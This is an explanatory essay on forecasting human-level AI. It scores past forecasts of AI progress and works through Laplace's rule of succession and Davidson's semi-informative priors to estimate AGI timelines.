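Armstrong and Sotala expected experts to be bad at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they repeat similar tasks and soon learn whether they were right. Nobody has received that feedback on a predicted date for human-level AI. Since 2019, however, people have made many forecasts about smaller developments in AI, and enough time has passed to score them.

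Forecasters did a mediocre job on one large set of questions about AI progress. Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned the 111 questions from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the crowd's combined forecasts. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that treats every value in the permitted range as equally likely gets zero. The crowd averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on Metaculus, even though the tournament offered prizes.

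The pooled errors had no clear direction. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubts that we can learn much about AI from those last two measures. The computing questions concerned a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on when conferences fall. Top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered a smaller set of questions from late 2019 and early 2020. They averaged 1.77, though on only eleven questions of the same type.

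The Forecasting Research Institute found larger errors in the same direction on benchmarks. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This result alone is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 2.3 per cent chance do sometimes happen, but both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores that models later achieved on three language and mathematics benchmarks. The superforecasters, who have the better general record, gave lower probabilities than the experts.

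*AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress in 2025. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for that year, it estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The project graded its own work, but it had no obvious reason to make the result look worse than it was.

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to forecast 2025. Epoch AI helped analyse the answers of 421 people. They were an unusual group, since half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

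| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Very small |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40 per cent | 40.7 per cent | Very small |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60 per cent | 72.6 per cent | Too slow |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62 per cent | 82 per cent | Too slow |
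| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88 per cent | 80.9 per cent | Too fast |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2 per cent | About 0.6 per cent | Too fast |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified may have been more accurate than it looks, because the benchmark's flawed tasks may have limited even a perfect programmer to a score of about 84 per cent.

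The revenue forecast was a clearer mistake. The survey gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was partly out of date. But Epoch AI calculates that even someone who started from the correct $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion. These forecasters were probably more optimistic about AI's near-term progress than almost anyone else, and they still underestimated what customers would pay. OpenAI also raised its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", which the forecasters had given only a 30 per cent chance.

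In these examples, forecasts underestimated test scores and sales more often than they overestimated them, with *AI 2027* as the main exception. This is evidence against the claim that AI forecasts are always too optimistic, but it doesn't show when human-level AI will arrive. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about what those scores mean for the arrival of human-level AI. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, disagrees in roughly this way with Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades and founded a company that aims to automate work.

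### Laplace's rule

The long wait is a different kind of evidence, and we can estimate how strong it is without knowing how AI works. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, also applies to events that have never happened.

Treat each year since 1956 as one attempt to build human-level AI, and assume that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, *p*. Laplace's starting assumption is that all values of *p* from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The chance of failing *n* years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and averaging this over all values of *p* gives 1/(*n* + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of failing *n* + *m* years in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing 1/(*n* + *m* + 1) by 1/(*n* + 1) gives the chance that the next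 *m* years will fail too, if the last *n* did. It is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), so the chance of success within the next *m* years is

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

After seventy years of failure, this rule gives a 10/81 chance of success in the next ten years, or 12 per cent, and a 20/91 chance in the next twenty, or 22 per cent. The same rule gave much higher chances when the field was young. In 1966, after ten years of failure, the chance of success within twenty years was 20/31, or 65 per cent. In 1960, when Simon predicted that machines would do any work within twenty years, it was 80 per cent, so anyone who used the rule then would have agreed with the optimists.

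The formula reaches 50 per cent when *m* equals *n* + 1, so someone who follows the rule always expects to wait about as long again as people have waited already. That meant eleven years in 1966 and means seventy-one now. The computer scientists surveyed in 1972 gave a median of fifty years when the rule would have given seventeen, so they must have had other reasons to expect a long wait.

Laplace's rule gives implausibly high early chances for an ambitious research project because it starts by assuming that all values of *p* are equally likely. The average of those values is one half, so the rule gave a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year and 91 per cent in the first ten. The early figures also depend on how one divides up time. With two-year attempts, the chance of success in the first decade was 83 per cent, and with monthly attempts it was 99 per cent. The division hardly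 matters now, since counting in months instead of years raises the figure for the next ten years only from 12.3 to 12.5 per cent.

### A lower chance at the start

Davidson tried to fix the rule in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). He defined AGI as programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. He asked what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and were told only, once a year, how much research had been done and that no one had built AGI yet.

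Davidson let the user choose the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/*N*, one can imagine having already seen *N* attempts before the real ones began, of which one succeeded. After *n* real failures, there have been *N* + *n* attempts and still only one success, so the chance for the next year is 1/(*N* + *n*). The chance of failing in each of the next *m* years is a product of fractions:

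(*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*) × (*N* + *n*)/(*N* + *n* + 1) × …

The top of each fraction cancels the bottom of the one before, which leaves (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). The chance of success within *m* years is therefore *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). When *N* is 2, this is Laplace's rule.

Davidson's central assumption is a 1/300 chance of success in the first year, which implies an even chance of success within the first 299 years. After seventy years of failure, the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/379, or 2.6 per cent.

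When the starting chance is this low, the long wait makes little difference. Seventy years of failure reduce the chance of success in the next year only from 1/300 to 1/370, whereas under Laplace's rule it would have fallen from 1/2 to 1/72. The wait is strong evidence against an initial expectation of quick success, but very weak evidence against an initial view that the project might take centuries.

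The same contrast appears if we allow that AGI may be impossible. Suppose two people in 1956 each gave this a 10 per cent chance. One used Laplace's rule, which implies a 1/71 chance of seventy straight failures if AGI is possible. The other used a first-year chance of 1/300, which implies a chance of 299/369, or 81 per cent. After seventy years of failure, the first person should think there is an 89 per cent chance that AGI is impossible, and the second about a 12 per cent chance. Davidson mentions this as another reason to avoid a high starting chance.

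### Where 1/300 comes from

Davidson chose the first-year chance using four reference classes, sets of past cases used to judge how likely an outcome is in a new case. He called all the resulting arguments fairly weak.

- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed eleven successes, with a median time of 75 years. After allowing for the fact that he had picked successful fields, he got 1/300 as a conservative estimate, 1/50 as an optimistic one, and 1/3,000 as the lowest he thought defensible.
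- Technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. If people gave ten such projects a high yearly chance each, they would have to expect a world-changing invention every few years. This suggested an upper limit of 1/100, or 1/300 on a stricter view.
- Inventions that transformed work and society. He assumed there had been two in history, allowed for faster technological progress today, and got an upper limit of 1/130.
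- Famous mathematical conjectures. About one unsolved conjecture in 170 gets solved in a given year.

Conjectures have the best data of the four classes, but Davidson thought they were the least informative because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He considered ambitious technologies the most relevant class, but he had only eleven examples of them, which he had chosen himself.

This table applies his formula to 2026, with seventy years of failure in every row.

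| First-year chance | Where it comes from | Next 10 years | Next 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Laplace's rule | 12 per cent | 22 per cent |
| 1/50 | Ambitious technologies, optimistic | 7.8 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 1/130 | Inventions that transformed society, upper limit | 4.8 per cent | 9.1 per cent |
| 1/170 | Mathematical conjectures | 4.0 per cent | 7.7 per cent |
| 1/300 | Davidson's central choice | 2.6 per cent | 5.1 per cent |
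| 1/3,000 | Ambitious technologies, lowest defensible | 0.3 per cent | 0.6 per cent |

The starting date matters less. Davidson considered starting in 2000 instead of 1956, because a computer comparable to the brain first became affordable around then, at $1 billion. That change raises the estimate only from 2.6 to 3.0 per cent. He also considered 5000 BC, because people have always wanted to automate their work. Technology advanced so slowly for most of that time that he counted the years before 1956 as only 140 to 220 modern ones.

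### Counting effort instead of years

Many more people work on AI now than in 1966, and they have far more computing power, so a year of research today should arguably count as more than one attempt. Davidson therefore also counted attempts in researcher-years (one person working for one year) and in computing power. He counted percentage increases instead of absolute amounts because nobody knows even roughly how much work AGI will take.

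When attempts are measured by research effort, one attempt is a 1 per cent increase in the total researcher-years so far. A field that grows steadily by 4 per cent a year, the long-run average for American research, makes about four attempts a year. Davidson assumed that AI would grow by 11 per cent a year, which gives more than ten attempts, so each year of AI research counts as about 2.7 ordinary years. If 1/300 is the right first-year chance for an ordinary field, and the last seventy years counted as ordinary ones, the chance for the next ten years is 27/396, or 6.8 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent if those ten years were ordinary too.

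Growth in computing power has an even larger effect. Suppose the computing used for the largest systems doubled every 20 months until 2010 and has grown 4.5-fold a year since. That makes about 32 doublings in the first 54 years and 35 in the last 16. If each doubling counts as one attempt, more than half of all attempts have happened since 2010. Ten more years at the same rate would add about 22 doublings, and Laplace's rule would then give a chance of 22/90, or 24 per cent, twice the result when each calendar year counts as one attempt. If growth fell back to one doubling every 20 months, the next ten years would add only six doublings, and the chance would be 8 per cent.

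Counting effort in this way assumes that more effort brings success closer. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which hard work and money can accomplish, from insight, which is much harder to schedule. They give Moore's law, the steady doubling of components on a chip, as an example of grind, and the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that needs insight. Mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove it. If AGI depends mainly on a missing idea, thousands of new data centres might not bring it much closer, although they would let researchers test their ideas sooner.

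Davidson's own figures are for the sixteen years from 2021 to the end of 2036.

| How he counts attempts | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1 per cent | 4 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Researcher-years | 2 per cent | 8 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Computing power | 2 per cent | 15 per cent | 22 per cent |

Part of the jump in the last row comes from a later starting date, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. Davidson combined the three methods, giving each 30 per cent of the initial weight and assigning the other 10 per cent to AGI being impossible. He put the overall probability of AGI at 8 per cent by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 per cent, and at 20 per cent by 2100. He chose the weights by intuition and encouraged readers to try their own.

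### Objections to the method

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to Davidson's framework, argued that the method was useless because there was no clear "first trial" and so no sensible probability to assign to it. The objection has some force. Nobody in 1956 was making a single attempt to build AGI that might have succeeded that December, so no amount of data could show that the chance was 1/300 rather than 1/500. The number is easier to defend as a summary of how long such projects take, and Davidson often used it that way.

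An academic who reviewed the report had a different concern, that the chance of success changes over time. If AGI needs three breakthroughs, the chance is close to zero before the first and much higher after the second. A government hostile to AI could lower it again. Davidson tested models in which researchers had to complete several steps in sequence. These gave much lower chances in the early decades, but after that they agreed with his simpler model to within a factor of two, because someone who knows only that AGI hasn't arrived can't tell how many steps remain.

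The reviewer also disliked reducing so much uncertainty to one number. A person may give heads a 50 per cent chance because she has tested the coin thoroughly or because she knows nothing about it, and she should be much less willing to bet heavily in the second case. The draft under review put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 7 per cent. The reviewer thought this was probably as reasonable as any other single number, but would not have bet money on it. Davidson largely accepted the point and described his results as one perspective among several.

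The most important limitation is that the person in isolation never hears what AI systems can do, which was a deliberate choice by Davidson. In 2021 he thought this made his estimates for the next few years too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. In 2026 it may make them too low, because AI systems now finish some tasks that take people days.

The method's answer today is therefore a starting point that needs adjusting. Suppose someone thinks we would be ten times as likely to see AI systems with today's abilities if AGI were less than ten years away as if it were further off. The 2.6 per cent from Davidson's central choice then becomes 21 per cent, and the 12 per cent from Laplace's rule becomes 58 per cent. The factor of ten is invented, and people disagree mainly about what it should be. Metaculus forecasters seem to think it is large, while Yann LeCun presumably thinks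 it is small.

### Which cases are comparable?

The fifteen failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection are closer to one failure than to fifteen separate ones. They all concerned the same event, and they failed because it had not happened. If it had happened in 1985, several of them would have looked accurate at the same time.

The field as a whole has been confident about human-level AI and turned out to be wrong once, in the 1950s and 1960s, and even then many researchers expressed no opinion. The boom of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems, a much more modest goal. Given one failure, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next wave of confidence will also fail at two-thirds. But the rule gives one half before there are any cases, so a single case supports hardly any conclusion.

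More cases have to come from outside AI, and the answer depends on which ones we choose. Scientists have worked on fusion power since the 1950s, often giving optimistic dates for success, and still have no commercial power station. People also failed for a long time to build a powered aeroplane. Wilbur Wright recalled that in 1901 he told his brother men would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903. Davidson's reviewers suggested ancient ambitions as another class, such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon, and of these four people have achieved only the moon flight.

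AI resembles each of these in some way, and no formula can determine which resemblance matters. The choice greatly affects the forecast. Even within Davidson's class of ambitious technologies, the chance for the next ten years ranges from 0.3 to 7.8 per cent, though both calculations include the same seventy years of failure.

Knowing why the early work failed helps narrow the choice of when to start counting. Someone who blames hand-written rules and slow computers could reasonably start in 2012, when neural networks came back, and count fourteen years of failure instead of seventy. With a first-year chance of 1/50, this raises the estimated chance of success in the next ten years from 7.8 to 14 per cent. Someone who thinks researchers still mistake success on well-defined tasks for general ability has no reason to restart the count.
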